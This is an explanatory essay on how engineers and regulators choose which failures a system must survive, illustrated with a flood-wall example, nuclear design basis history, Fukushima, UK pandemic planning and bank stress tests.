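# Designing for the Worst Plausible Failure Within a Bounded Operating Envelope

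## The two boundaries: which failures to survive and where to operate

Engineers commonly set two boundaries when they design systems whose failure could kill many people, such as nuclear reactors, aircraft and dams. The first separates the accidents the system must survive from those it need not. The second separates the conditions in which operators may run the system from those in which they must stop it. Bank supervisors do something similar when they require a bank to hold enough capital to get through a severe recession. These boundaries don't make a system safe against everything, but they replace an open-ended instruction to make it safe with a finite list of events and limits that engineers can calculate and inspectors can check.

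Nuclear engineers worked out much of the method in the 1940s and 1950s, and most of the vocabulary is theirs.

### A plant behind a flood wall

Suppose a plant that holds dangerous material stands on a river bank behind a wall. (All figures are illustrative.) The river normally stands at 2 metres on the local gauge. Hydrologists estimate a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a flood above 7 metres. The engineers decide that the wall must hold back a 7-metre flood, and they build it 8 metres high. The operators must shut the plant down when the river reaches 6 metres.

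A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, in this case high water. A failure is the loss of something the plant relies on, such as a section of wall, a pump, or an operator's response to an alarm. The consequence is the resulting harm, such as a release of the material into the town downstream. Likelihood is how often to expect an event, usually stated per year. Engineers estimate likelihood and consequence separately because a hazard can always be present but rarely do harm, and a very unlikely event can have enormous consequences.

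The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines the design basis as the range of "conditions and events taken explicitly into account" when engineers design a facility's structures and equipment, following set criteria, so that the facility "can withstand them without exceeding authorized limits". Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) adopts this wording in its guide for inspectors, *Design Basis Analysis* (2022). The plant behind the wall withstands the 7-metre flood in this narrow sense if it releases no more of the material than its licence permits, even if it loses its car park and a year of production.

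Floods above 7 metres are beyond the design basis. In its glossary entry *Beyond design-basis accidents*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the term for possible accident sequences that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely. Analysts still study such sequences to learn how much a design can withstand. The wall would probably hold back a 7.5-metre flood, but nobody guarantees it. The metre between the design flood and the top of the wall is the margin, which is the distance between a permitted limit and the point where the engineers expect failure. It allows for waves, settling of the ground under the wall, and error in the hydrologists' estimate.

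The 6-metre rule is part of the operating envelope, the set of conditions in which the plant may run and for which someone has justified its safety. Developers of automated vehicles write down a similar envelope of roads, weather and speeds, called an operational design domain. British nuclear operators must identify their limits in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and keep to them at all times.

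The two boundaries depend on each other. Suppose the engineers' calculation for the 7-metre flood assumes that the plant has been off for a day, its contents have cooled and the watertight doors are shut. The 6-metre rule is meant to make those assumptions true. ONR says that assumptions in the analysis are valid only if the plant's design and operation reflect them, so it treats the analysis as a source of operating limits. If operators kept the plant running until the river reached 6.8 metres, the wall might hold, but they would be relying on luck, because nobody had analysed a running plant in that much water.

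Cooper, a nuclear plant in Nebraska, came within inches of such a limit in March 2019. The Missouri River normally stands at about 880 feet above sea level there and the plant at 903 feet, according to the NRC's notice, *Cooper Nuclear Station Declaration of a Notification of Unusual Event* (2019). The operators began installing flood barriers when forecasts showed the river rising, and declared the lowest class of emergency at 899 feet. Their procedures required a shutdown at 901.5 feet, a foot and a half below the plant, and a higher class of emergency above 902 (NRC, 2019). The river stopped 4 inches short of the shutdown level, the Associated Press (2019) reported, and the plant generated power throughout.

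### What a 1-in-10,000-year flood means

A "100-year flood" does not arrive once a century on schedule. The phrase means that each year carries a 1 in 100 chance of a flood at least that large. If *p* is the chance in one year and *n* the number of years, the chance of at least one such flood is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Over a plant's 50-year life, a wall built only to the height of the 1-in-100-year flood has a 39.5% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of facing a bigger flood. For a wall built to the height of the 1-in-10,000-year flood, the chance is 0.5% (1 − 0.9999^50).

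If each plant has a 0.5% chance of meeting a flood beyond its design basis within the 50 years, a country with 100 such plants on separate rivers has a 39% chance that at least one will. The chance of a disaster is lower, because the margin and the plant's other protections could still prevent a release.

The formula also assumes that the chance of a flood is the same every year and that floods in different years are independent. A changing climate or new building upstream breaks the first assumption. Few rivers have more than a century or two of gauge readings, so hydrologists estimate the 1-in-10,000-year flood by extending a curve far past their data. If the 7-metre flood actually has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 4.9%, about ten times what the engineers believed.

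### Three other ways to design

The engineers could have designed for typical conditions with a 3-metre wall, which would keep the river out in most years and cost far less. People accept this approach for a street drain because an overflow does little harm and the city can learn from it and enlarge the pipe, but it is a poor rule where a single failure can poison a town.

The worst conceivable event gives designers no fixed limit to design for, because they can always conceive of a worse one. A record flood could coincide with a burst dam upstream, and both could happen during an earthquake. In *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (2016), Bartel gives the example of a meteor striking a reactor, which early US designers accepted as possible but did not treat as credible.

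American regulators once tried something close to this rule. In 1950 a committee advising the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that then ran and regulated US reactors, proposed an empty zone around each reactor. Goumri (2022), in *Making the accident hypothetical*, explains that the committee derived the distance by imagining a huge release from a reactor with no containment. The radius in miles was 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts, so a 250-megawatt reactor needed 5 miles and a modern one, producing about 3,000 megawatts of heat, would need 17. The rule soon proved unworkable even at Hanford, the vast and isolated site in Washington state where the government made plutonium, and it would have kept power stations far from the cities that would buy their electricity.

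A third option is to minimise expected harm over all events. The engineers would multiply the probability of each possible flood by the damage it would do, add up the results, and build the wall with the lowest total of expected damage and building cost. Suppose any flood that comes over the wall does $1 billion of damage. The expected loss is $10 million a year with a wall that fails only in floods rarer than 1 in 100 years, and $100,000 a year with one that fails only in floods rarer than 1 in 10,000 years. The higher wall is worth building if it costs less than an extra $9.9 million a year.

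In principle this is the best of the four methods. It counts small frequent floods as well as giant rare ones, and it does not treat a flood of 7.1 metres as different in kind from one of 6.9. But it needs a probability for everything. Design basis analysis needs only an estimate of how often the starting event occurs, usually compared with a frequency cut-off, and a calculation of whether the plant would withstand it. In the approach ONR describes, analysts test the design against fixed rules instead of quantifying risk, and they cover their uncertainty with pessimistic assumptions. For example, they assume that one of the safety measures they are relying on has failed, and they do not count on ordinary equipment that might help. For the flooded plant, that would mean running the calculation with the most important pump out of action.

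### Where the method came from

Reactor regulators adopted design basis accidents largely because they could not do the calculations that the expected-harm method requires. The AEC's advisers knew in 1950 that other industries used probabilities. Wellock, the NRC's historian, writes in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021) that they would have stopped worrying about Hanford if someone had shown that the chance of a reactor disaster there was one in a million. In 1953 the head of statistics at General Electric, which ran the site, proposed estimating this chance by breaking a disaster into a chain of small malfunctions and combining their probabilities. The company concluded within eight months that it could not produce realistic figures. Bartel recounts that its staff had trouble imagining all the routes to failure, the failure records did not suit the calculation, and its statisticians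 knew little about reactors while its engineers knew little about statistics.

Regulators relied instead on what Wellock calls the three D's: design basis accidents, deterministic design and defence in depth.

Design basis accidents were first called maximum credible accidents. The designer of a reactor had to identify the worst accident that experts considered credible and show that it would not have catastrophic consequences for people nearby. Experts judged credibility partly by counting faults. An accident that needed only one fault was credible, while one that needed more than three or four simultaneous, independent faults might not be. Goumri reports that Clifford Beck, who led the AEC's work on siting rules, conceded in 1959 that it was "inherently impossible to give an objective definition" of a credible accident. The AEC still made the concept the basis of licensing.

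Deterministic design meant that regulators chose the accident in advance and asked whether the plant would survive it, without considering how likely it was. They compensated for limited knowledge by being pessimistic. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, describe how the AEC assumed the worst probable conditions for each accident and required several sets of backup equipment.

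Defence in depth means placing several independent layers of protection between a hazard and the people it could harm, so that no single layer has to be perfect. The name comes from the trench systems of the First World War. According to the NRC's history, *Defense in Depth*, engineers at Hanford spoke of "lines of defense" during the Second World War, and the present term seems to have first appeared there in 1958. In a power reactor, the fuel sits in a metal sheath, inside a steel vessel, inside a containment building. The plant behind the flood wall would have watertight doors and pumps in case water got past the wall, generators on high ground in case the power lines fell, and an evacuation plan for the town.

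Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, illustrate the idea with a ship. Four fairly reliable engines are less likely to leave it adrift than a single engine, however much care goes into that engine. Suppose each engine has a 1 in 100 chance of failing on a voyage. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all four is 1 in 100 million. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of dirty fuel stopping every engine at once, the fuel accounts for nearly all the danger, and a fifth engine using it would hardly help. Fitting engines of different types reduces the risk of such common-cause failures, which is why Drouin and colleagues consider the diversity of safeguards as well as their number. They also found almost no guidance on how much defence in depth is enough in some sixty years of documents.

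Limited knowledge justifies layers as much as calculation does. In *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System*, the NRC's own advisers defended layers as a way to compensate for a limited ability to understand a plant's risks.

In 1957 the AEC published *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740), which examined how large accidents outside the design basis might be. Brookhaven National Laboratory did the study, which Congress wanted for a bill on insuring reactor owners. WASH-740 assumed that a typical reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat lost its cooling water and that both the emergency cooling and the containment failed. It estimated that such an accident could cause 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. Time magazine later judged that this example had probably turned more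 people against nuclear power than any critic's argument.

The AEC polled experts on how likely this was and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. Some experts refused to give a number, Bartel writes, because doing so would support the idea that the chance could be estimated.

Attempts in the mid-1960s to estimate the probability of a major accident supported those who had refused to do so. Wellock describes two estimates that the AEC obtained while updating WASH-740. One, from limited operating data, could show only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. The other, which combined judgment with failure data, put the odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion per year. Multiplying these estimates by the 3,400 deaths in the 1957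 study gives an expected toll per reactor that ranges from nearly seven deaths a year to practically none. No one could choose a design by minimising a quantity that uncertain. The AEC left the update unpublished and kept to its rules.

Those rules had their own weakness, because until 1966 regulators had counted on the containment building to hold whatever happened inside it. While reviewing two larger reactors that year, they realised that a melted core might break through. Alvin Weinberg, then director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later wrote that after this the industry could no longer call a severe release impossible and had to argue that it was very improbable, which brought back the question that the design basis accident had let everyone avoid.

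In 1967 the British safety expert F. R. Farmer argued that picking a few accidents to analyse was arbitrary, and proposed analysing a whole spectrum of them by probability and consequence. He set stricter limits on large accidents than multiplying probability by consequence would give, because he believed the public minded one great accident more than many small ones. The first full study of this kind for US reactors followed in 1975. Critics attacked its data and its claims to precision, and the NRC partly disowned it in 1979, but it had identified weaknesses that contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island two months later. Regulators have since used both methods. ONR expects nuclear operators to combine design basis analysis with probabilistic analysis and a separate study of severe accidents.

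## Where plausible ends: four ways to draw the line

A design basis leaves out events that somebody has judged too unlikely to plan for. The engineers who built the flood wall could have made that judgement in at least four ways. They chose a frequency, 1 in 10,000 a year, and ignored any flood rarer than that. They could instead have asked experts to name the worst flood they found believable, added a metre to the highest flood on record, or tried to calculate the largest flood the weather could produce in the valley. Regulators and governments use all four rules, and each rule could lead to a different wall on the same river.

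### Expert judgement

Early reactor regulators relied on experts to say which accidents were credible. Expert judgment doesn't require a long record of failures, which makes it attractive for new technologies. Bank supervisors now use it to choose a "severe but plausible" recession, and AI developers use it to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they promise extra precautions.

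Its weakness is that people stop studying whatever the experts have ruled out. By the late 1960s the US reactor industry had decided that a core meltdown was not credible, because emergency cooling would prevent it. Wellock recounts that the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, thought research into extreme accidents unnecessary, since "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur". The AEC moved its research from molten cores to emergency cooling. It also left the most severe accidents out of its environmental reviews because it judged their probability to be 1 in 100 million. The new Environmental Protection Agency pressed it for a better basis than judgement.

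General Electric also dismissed the possibility of a meltdown except in a natural disaster, but it complained that the AEC's list of accidents overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious ones. The company was right about the small mishaps. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, although no large pipe had broken.

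The British government applies expert judgement to national risks. It plans for floods, power cuts, epidemics and attacks around a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each, which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as "the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes". The definition has hardly changed since the 2015 edition of the *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, in which officials chose a "challenging" version of each scenario after excluding "highly implausible" ones.

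The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (July 2026) covers 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios. Departments write the scenarios, and panels from industry, universities, charities and local bodies challenge them. Officials place each scenario in one of five likelihood bands. The bands cover the next five years for accidents and natural events, and the next two years for deliberate attacks. The last column converts the five-year figures to a yearly chance.

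| Score | Chance within five years | Approximate chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | below 1 in 2,500 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 500 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 1 in 500 to 1 in 100 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1 in 100 to 1 in 18 |
| 5 | above 25% | above 1 in 18 |

A pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and has the highest score for impact. The scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill. The Cabinet Office's *Pandemic* entry in an earlier edition of the register also assumed that 4% of those who fell ill would need hospital care and 2.5% would die, which meant 1.34 million patients and up to 840,000 deaths. These figures are for an unmitigated pandemic, in which neither the public nor the government slows the spread.

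Planners evidently mean different things by "plausible". Even at the low end of its likelihood band, such a pandemic is about a thousand times more likely than the rarest faults that British reactor designers normally have to consider.

Officials also decide which risks to assess at all. An undated guide to the method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published among its evidence, normally requires an event to have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. The guide mistakenly gives this as 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million, instead of 0.001%. Officials could also set a risk aside because they had too little evidence to assess it, or because a more likely risk would have similar effects.

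British planning before Covid-19 tested the method severely. Influenza topped the government's list of civil emergencies from 2005 until just before the pandemic. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, officials told him that a pandemic had a 3% chance of occurring in any year, "based on 3 pandemics in the 20th century", and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Module 1 Full Report*, 2024).

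Three events in a century are too few to estimate a frequency precisely. At the 95% confidence level, they are consistent with a true rate between 0.6% and 9% a year. The briefing also paired the frequency of any pandemic with the deaths from the worst one, although only one of the three, the 1918 influenza, killed hundreds of thousands of people in Britain. Under its *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 register, the Cabinet Office now estimates the likelihood of the worst-case scenario itself.

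The old scenario was severe enough if measured by deaths alone. Covid-19 had killed more than 230,000 people in the UK by the end of 2023, although lockdowns and vaccines kept the number down. But planners had prepared for the wrong disease. The Inquiry found that they relied too heavily on influenza and so excluded other kinds of pandemic. The 2017 register's separate scenario for new infectious diseases involved only several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths.

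Planners also concentrated on coping with the sick instead of stopping the disease from spreading, and assumed that the illness and deaths in the scenario were inevitable. They therefore gave too little attention to testing, contact tracing and isolation. They also did not consider how the response itself could cause harm.

The devolved governments repeated these mistakes because they copied the UK's method. Scotland's only assessment, in 2018, was largely the UK's with Scottish population figures. Wales had no national risk register, and Northern Ireland followed the UK approach. Although four governments appeared to have examined the risk, they all relied on London's analysis and shared its mistakes.

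The Inquiry recommended moving away from relying on single worst cases. In 2021, officials had already commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering's *NSRA Methodology Review* and asked whether each risk needed several scenarios. In its reply to the Inquiry, the UK Government (2025) agreed that planners should not use one scenario in isolation and pointed out that its guidance already requires several. But it kept a "plausible yet challenging" worst case as the benchmark for general response capabilities.

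This defence is reasonable for hospital beds and mortuaries, which any severe epidemic would fill. It works less well for tests and border controls, whose usefulness depends on how a disease spreads as well as how many people it kills. The UK Health Security Agency has gone further in this direction with its *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which has a worst case for each hazard and groups the hazards into seven themes, including diseases spread by blood, contact and insects.

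### The worst event on record

Engineers can set the limit from records of past events, which seems to avoid this judgement. They take the largest event, add a margin for anything the record may have missed, and design for the total.

How much protection does the record itself give? Suppose the engineers have *m* years of flood readings and the plant will run for *n* years. If all the years are alike and independent, the highest flood of the whole *m* + *n* years is equally likely to fall in any one of them. The chance that it falls within the plant's life, and so breaks the old record, is

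*n* / (*m* + *n*)

With 100 years of readings and a 50-year design life, the chance of a reading worse than any on record is 1 in 3, and with 400 years of readings it is still 1 in 9. The margin has to cover these worse readings, but the record alone gives little basis for deciding how big it should be.

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) followed this rule at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. In 1966 it based the plant's defences on the highest tsunami measured at a nearby port, 3.1 metres, which an earthquake in Chile had caused six years earlier. In 2002 TEPCO raised the figure to 5.7 metres, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. Engineers modelled earthquakes that had caused tsunamis on the coast, varied details such as their position and angle, and took the highest resulting wave. A recalculation in 2009 gave 6.1 metres.

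On 11 March 2011 a tsunami of about 14 metres hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima faced 14-metre tsunami*. The water flooded the emergency power supplies, three reactors melted down, and regulators around the world began reviewing the plants they oversee.

TEPCO had already calculated a wave of this size. A government panel warned in 2002 that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the deep trench off northern Japan, including stretches where nobody had recorded one. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers modelled the 1896 earthquake, which had devastated the coast farther north, as if it had happened off Fukushima, and got a tsunami height of 15.7 metres. Managers asked the civil engineers for further study and left the defences as they were. According to the campaign report *후쿠시마의 교훈(영문)* ("Lessons of Fukushima"), TEPCO did not tell the regulator that a tsunami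 could exceed 10 metres until four days before the disaster.

The engineers were more accurate in 2008 because they asked what could happen at the site instead of what had happened there. A longer record would also have helped. In July 869 the Jogan tsunami flooded the Sendai plain, north of the plant. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) cites a survey which found that it flooded an area comparable to that flooded in 2011. Historians and geologists generally considered it the largest tsunami known in north-east Japan before 2011. "The worst on record" therefore depended on how far back TEPCO looked and what it accepted as a record, and both were matters of judgement.

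A large enough margin can make up for a poor estimate. The Onagawa nuclear plant was 80 kilometres from the centre of the earthquake, about half as far away as Fukushima Daiichi, and a 13-metre tsunami hit it. The main part of the plant stood higher than that. The sea flooded some cooling pumps and disabled two emergency generators, but three others kept working and all three reactors shut down safely. *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu) contrasts Onagawa's survival with the disaster at Fukushima Daiichi, where the wave was about as high.

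### A physical maximum

If the past is a poor guide, engineers can try to calculate the physical maximum. Dam designers have done this for rain since the mid-twentieth century. A dam can fail if more water arrives than its spillway can release, because water pouring over the top may wash the structure away. For dams whose failure would probably kill people, American designers commonly start from the probable maximum precipitation. Hydrologists have traditionally defined this as the greatest depth of rain physically possible over a given area and duration, at a particular place and season.

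Hydrologists cannot derive the largest plausible rainfall from physics alone, so they start with the largest storms on record and increase their rainfall. Suppose a storm dropped 300 millimetres of rain from air that held 50 millimetres of water, and the most humid air ever measured in the region in that season held 65. The hydrologists multiply the rain by 65/50, or 1.3, and get 390 millimetres. They apply other great storms from similar country to the valley being studied, adjust them in the same way, and draw a curve over all the results. They then use a model of the river to calculate the flood this rain would cause, and engineers size the spillway to pass it.

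The procedure improves on the plain record because it includes storms from elsewhere and corrects for humidity. But it assumes that rainfall rises in proportion to the moisture in the air, and that at least one storm in the collection turned moisture into rain about as efficiently as any storm can. Nobody can confirm that 390 millimetres is the limit, because a century without a larger storm would show only that such storms are rare, while a single larger storm would refute it. The limit also rises with warming, since air can hold about 7% more water for each additional degree Celsius.

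Estimates of the largest earthquake to expect can be far too low. In 2005, the Japanese government's hazard map put the maximum off Fukushima and neighbouring Miyagi at magnitude 7.7 to 8.0. The 2011 earthquake reached 9.0. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so the earthquake released about 32 times as much as one of magnitude 8.0, the top of the expected range.

The National Research Council gives two reasons for the error. The mapmakers had divided north-eastern Japan into five zones and did not consider that one earthquake might break through several at once. They also relied on older magnitude scales that level off for very large earthquakes. The scale based on surface waves levels off at around 8, and the 2011 earthquake measured only 8.2 on it. Magnitudes in the historical record were therefore capped, and the mapmakers may have mistaken that cap for a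 physical limit on earthquake size.

They had evidence to the contrary. Four earthquakes of magnitude 9 or more had struck similar plate boundaries elsewhere in the previous century, and papers in 2007 and 2008 suggested that one could occur at any such boundary.

In *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), a committee of the US National Academies proposed abandoning the idea of a physical maximum for rain. It recommended keeping the term "probable maximum precipitation" but redefining it as a depth of rain with an extremely low probability of being exceeded in any year, in a specified climate. Over time, detailed weather and climate models would simulate many more extreme storms than the historical record contains. The change could affect many dams, since more than 16,000 in the United States could kill people if they failed.

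The main advantage of building a spillway for a flood of stated probability is that the chance of a worse flood is known, whereas building for the "maximum" flood suggests that the spillway can never be too small. Engineers can also revise a probability as the climate warms without explaining how a physical limit was exceeded. However, regulators must openly decide what chance of killing people downstream is acceptable, and the models must reproduce storms that hardly anyone has observed.

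### A frequency cut-off

F. R. Farmer set out his 1967 proposal as a graph. One axis showed the size of a release of iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine that collects in the thyroid gland, and the other showed the probability of a release that size. A line across the graph marked the highest probability he would accept for each size. Designers would have to bring every accident they could think of below the line.

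This graph has no fixed point at which an accident stops being plausible. A small release might be acceptable once in a thousand years and a large one only once in a million years. The line bends because Farmer was extra strict about large accidents. With an exponent of 1.5, for example, a release ten times as large would have to be about 32 times as rare (10^1.5), not ten times.

ONR uses a graded version of the same idea. It sets a permitted radiation dose for each range of fault frequencies, with higher doses for rarer faults. It expects design basis analysis for any fault that could exceed its permitted dose if no safety system responded. Designers may leave faults rarer than about 1 in 100,000 a year (10^-5) out of this analysis, but they must still consider severe ones by other methods.

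Natural hazards have a different threshold, 1 in 10,000 a year, because ONR does not think anyone can reliably estimate the 1-in-100,000-year flood or earthquake. It asks for a pessimistic estimate of the 1-in-10,000-year event's size and its effect on the plant. The hydrologists at the flood wall would take a height from the upper end of their range for that flood instead of extending their curve to the 1-in-100,000-year flood.

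A threshold gives people a reason to divide one danger into several. Suppose a pipe can break in four places, each with a frequency of 0.75 in 100,000 a year. Each break alone falls below ONR's threshold, but together they amount to 3 in 100,000 a year, which is above it. ONR therefore expects designers to add up the frequencies of all the versions of a fault that the same safety measures must handle, including the mild ones, even though the analysis uses the most demanding version.

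ONR also has a cut-off for chains of failures, typically 1 in 10 million a year (10^-7) at a plant that could do great harm. It will not accept a claim that common-cause failures disable even a simple safety system less than once in 100,000 demands. If a fault occurs once in 100 years, the chance in any year that it occurs and its safety system also fails is then at best

1/100 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000

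which only just reaches the cut-off. For more frequent faults the designers normally have to provide a second, different kind of system.

### Checking a chance of one in ten million

Regulators learned to distrust very small probability estimates in a dispute over reactors that fail to shut down. About once a year, each reactor must shut down immediately because of an ordinary disturbance, such as a loss of water supply to the boilers. If the control rods do not go in, the reactor can overheat badly. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, estimated that the rods would fail to go in about once in every 1,000 times they were needed. At that rate, a country with 1,000 reactors could expect about one such failure a year.

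All four American reactor makers replied that the accident was not credible. General Electric put the chance of a failure to shut down at 2.4 × 10^-15, or about 1 in 400 trillion. If each reactor were called on to shut down once a year, 1,000 reactors would average one failure in about 400 billion years.

Designers can get a number like this by multiplying probabilities. If five devices each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, all five fail together once in 10^15 demands. But a shared cause, such as the dirty fuel on the ship, can disable them all. Epler had allowed for an electrical fire or a manufacturing fault in every device. A shared defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

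Wellock reports that Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called General Electric's estimate "nonsense" and told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the figure between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. General Electric was claiming a reliability about four billion times higher than ONR's present standard would allow, given common-cause failures.

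Experience supported the sceptics. In February 1983 the automatic shutdown system of a Westinghouse reactor at Salem, New Jersey, failed twice in four days because circuit breakers stuck. Operators stopped the reactor by hand both times, and after the first failure they did not realise that the automatic system had failed. The following year the NRC issued a rule requiring more protection against such failures.

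During the dispute, the AEC's staff adopted an informal goal that a major accident should have a probability of no more than 1 in a million a year. Any single route to one, such as a failure to shut down, was to have a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million a year. But nobody could show that a reactor met this goal.

Statisticians have a short calculation, the rule of three, for how much a clean record proves. If a failure has probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is

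(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*np*)

If each trial independently has probability *p* of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So if *n* trials pass without a failure, the 95% upper bound on *p* is roughly 3/*n*. A higher failure rate is still possible, but it would produce no failures in *n* trials less than one time in 20.

Epler's estimate was therefore easy to test. If shutdown systems failed much less often than once in 1,000 demands, about 3,000 demands without a failure would have been enough to show he was wrong. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10 million per reactor-year takes about 30 million reactor-years without a failure, which the world's 400 or so power reactors would need 75,000 years to accumulate. Power reactors have so far run for about 20,000 reactor-years in total, and even a perfect record over that period would show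 only that the rate was below about 1 in 6,700 per reactor-year. A single failure would raise the bound by more than half, to 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of reactor-years.

The rule also assumes that the trials are alike and independent, and reactor-years often are not. Fukushima Daiichi had six reactors on one stretch of coast, so a year there without a large tsunami counted as one trial, not six. A design change can also make much of the earlier record irrelevant.

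Engineers make up for the shortage of data by testing parts separately. Suppose a serious accident requires a pipe break, with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 a year, followed by the failure of two cooling systems that each fail once in 100 demands. Multiplying these gives 1 in 10 million a year. Supporting the three numbers separately takes about 3,000 pipe-years and 300 tests of each system, which an industry can manage. But multiplying them assumes that the failures are independent, which those tests cannot show. The same assumption undermined General Electric's figure.

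ONR accepts several kinds of evidence that a fault is infrequent, including operating records, calculations from component failures, design codes and expert opinion. It expects any figure near 1 in 100,000 a year to be very uncertain, so it describes the threshold as "about" that value. For the same reason, it tells inspectors to look for cliff edges, where a small error in the estimate would make a large difference to safety. If the frequency of a fault remains very uncertain, inspectors can judge the design by the consequences instead.

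## Stress tests: finding a severe but plausible scenario and reading the result

Once engineers have decided how large a flood to plan for, they must work out what it would do to the plant behind the flood wall. A stress test is a trial or calculation of how a system fares under a chosen severe scenario. Engineers might suppose that the river reaches 7.5 metres, one pump is out of action and the access road is under water, then calculate which rooms would flood and how long the cooling would last.

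Bank supervisors run the best-known stress tests. They set out a severe recession, with figures for output, unemployment, interest rates and house prices, and calculate how much capital each bank would have left at the end. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. The Bank of England's *Stress testing* page lists similar tests for insurers and clearing houses, and separate ones for disruption such as cyber attacks. European regulators borrowed the name for their review of nuclear plants after Fukushima.

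A stress test checks how something performs in harsher conditions than an ordinary test uses, often beyond its design basis. An ordinary test checks that it works in the conditions it was built for, as when operators start a standby pump every month. In *Systematic and Systemic Stress Tests*, Summer and Breuer (2019) ask which plausible scenarios lead to losses that could substantially impair a bank's business. These scenarios aren't forecasts, so a supervisor who publishes one with 10% unemployment isn't predicting that rate. A stress test also covers only the scenarios tested, whereas a proof covers every case within its assumptions. If the plant survives a 7.5-metre flood with the first pump broken, the engineers still don't know whether it would survive with the second one broken.

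### What regulators mean by "severe but plausible"

In 2005 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, asked for stress scenarios that are plausible and severe, and that suggest ways to reduce the risk. Severity matters because a bank learns little from a mild scenario and may be wrongly reassured by it. The scenario also has to be plausible, or managers will be unsure whether to act on the result.

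British regulators also apply the phrase "severe but plausible" to breakdowns in service. A financial firm must list its important business services, such as paying out pensions, and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption it could allow before the harm became intolerable. Since March 2025, firms have had to stay within these tolerances during any severe but plausible disruption.

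The rules don't define "severe but plausible". The Investment Association's *Operational Resilience* (2024), a guide from the trade body for British investment managers, reports that firms interpret the phrase differently and are unsure what would count. For clearing houses and similar institutions, the rules use "extreme but plausible". This means the same thing, and the regulators copied the word "extreme" from European legislation, but some firms thought it meant something worse.

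The regulators deliberately left "severe but plausible" undefined. They argued that the right severity depends on a firm's size and complexity, and that firms have their own reasons to choose well, because a board that tests only mild scenarios may be taking risks it doesn't understand. The second argument is only partly convincing, since customers and other firms bear much of the harm from an outage. The regulators also wanted firms to focus less on how probable an incident is and more on whether it could happen, because many improbable incidents have happened. This makes it harder to decide which scenarios are too unlikely to count as plausible. Nuclear regulators have a frequency cut-off for this, although its value is open to argument.

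Fourteen investment firms compiled a library of scenarios from their own tests and from real incidents at other companies. They gave each scenario a short and a long duration. In their view, a scenario that lasts less than the short duration may not be severe enough, and one that lasts more than the long duration starts to become implausible.

| Disruption | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the staff in every relevant team unavailable | 2 weeks | 1 month |
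| An office or data centre unusable | 24 hours | 6 months |
| One essential technology lost | 48 hours | 120 hours |
| A ransomware attack on essential technology | 72 hours | 2 weeks |
| A major outside technology provider unavailable | 12 hours | 24 hours |

These limits combine expert judgement with the worst events on record, so they have the weaknesses of both. If most of the industry adopts them, it will share any mistakes in them, as the devolved governments did when they copied the UK government's pandemic scenario.

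The rules require firms to stay within tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios, but supervisors also want firms to make their tests harder until something fails. Finding that breaking point is useful, but it may also produce evidence that the firm is breaking the rules. The Investment Association suggests fixing a baseline scenario for compliance, then adding problems one at a time to find the point of failure. It reports that regulators have responded well to firms that presented scenarios they could not withstand.

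### Searching for the worst scenario

People who pick scenarios by hand can miss the one that would do the most damage. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009) proposed a systematic search instead in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*. The analyst draws a boundary around the scenarios plausible enough to consider, and a computer finds the one inside it that causes the largest loss.

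The boundary needs a measure of plausibility that works for several changes at once. A scenario is less plausible if unemployment or house prices move a long way from their averages, and also if they move in an unusual combination, such as unemployment soaring while house prices boom. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of both. Suppose *x* and *y* are two risk factors, measured in standard deviations from their averages, and ρ is the correlation between them. The distance *d* of a scenario from normal conditions is given by

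*d*² = (*x*² − 2ρ*xy* + *y*²) / (1 − ρ²)

For any number of factors, the formula is *d*² = (**r** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**r** − **μ**), where **r** lists the factors' values in the scenario, **μ** lists their averages, and **Σ** is the matrix of their variances and covariances.

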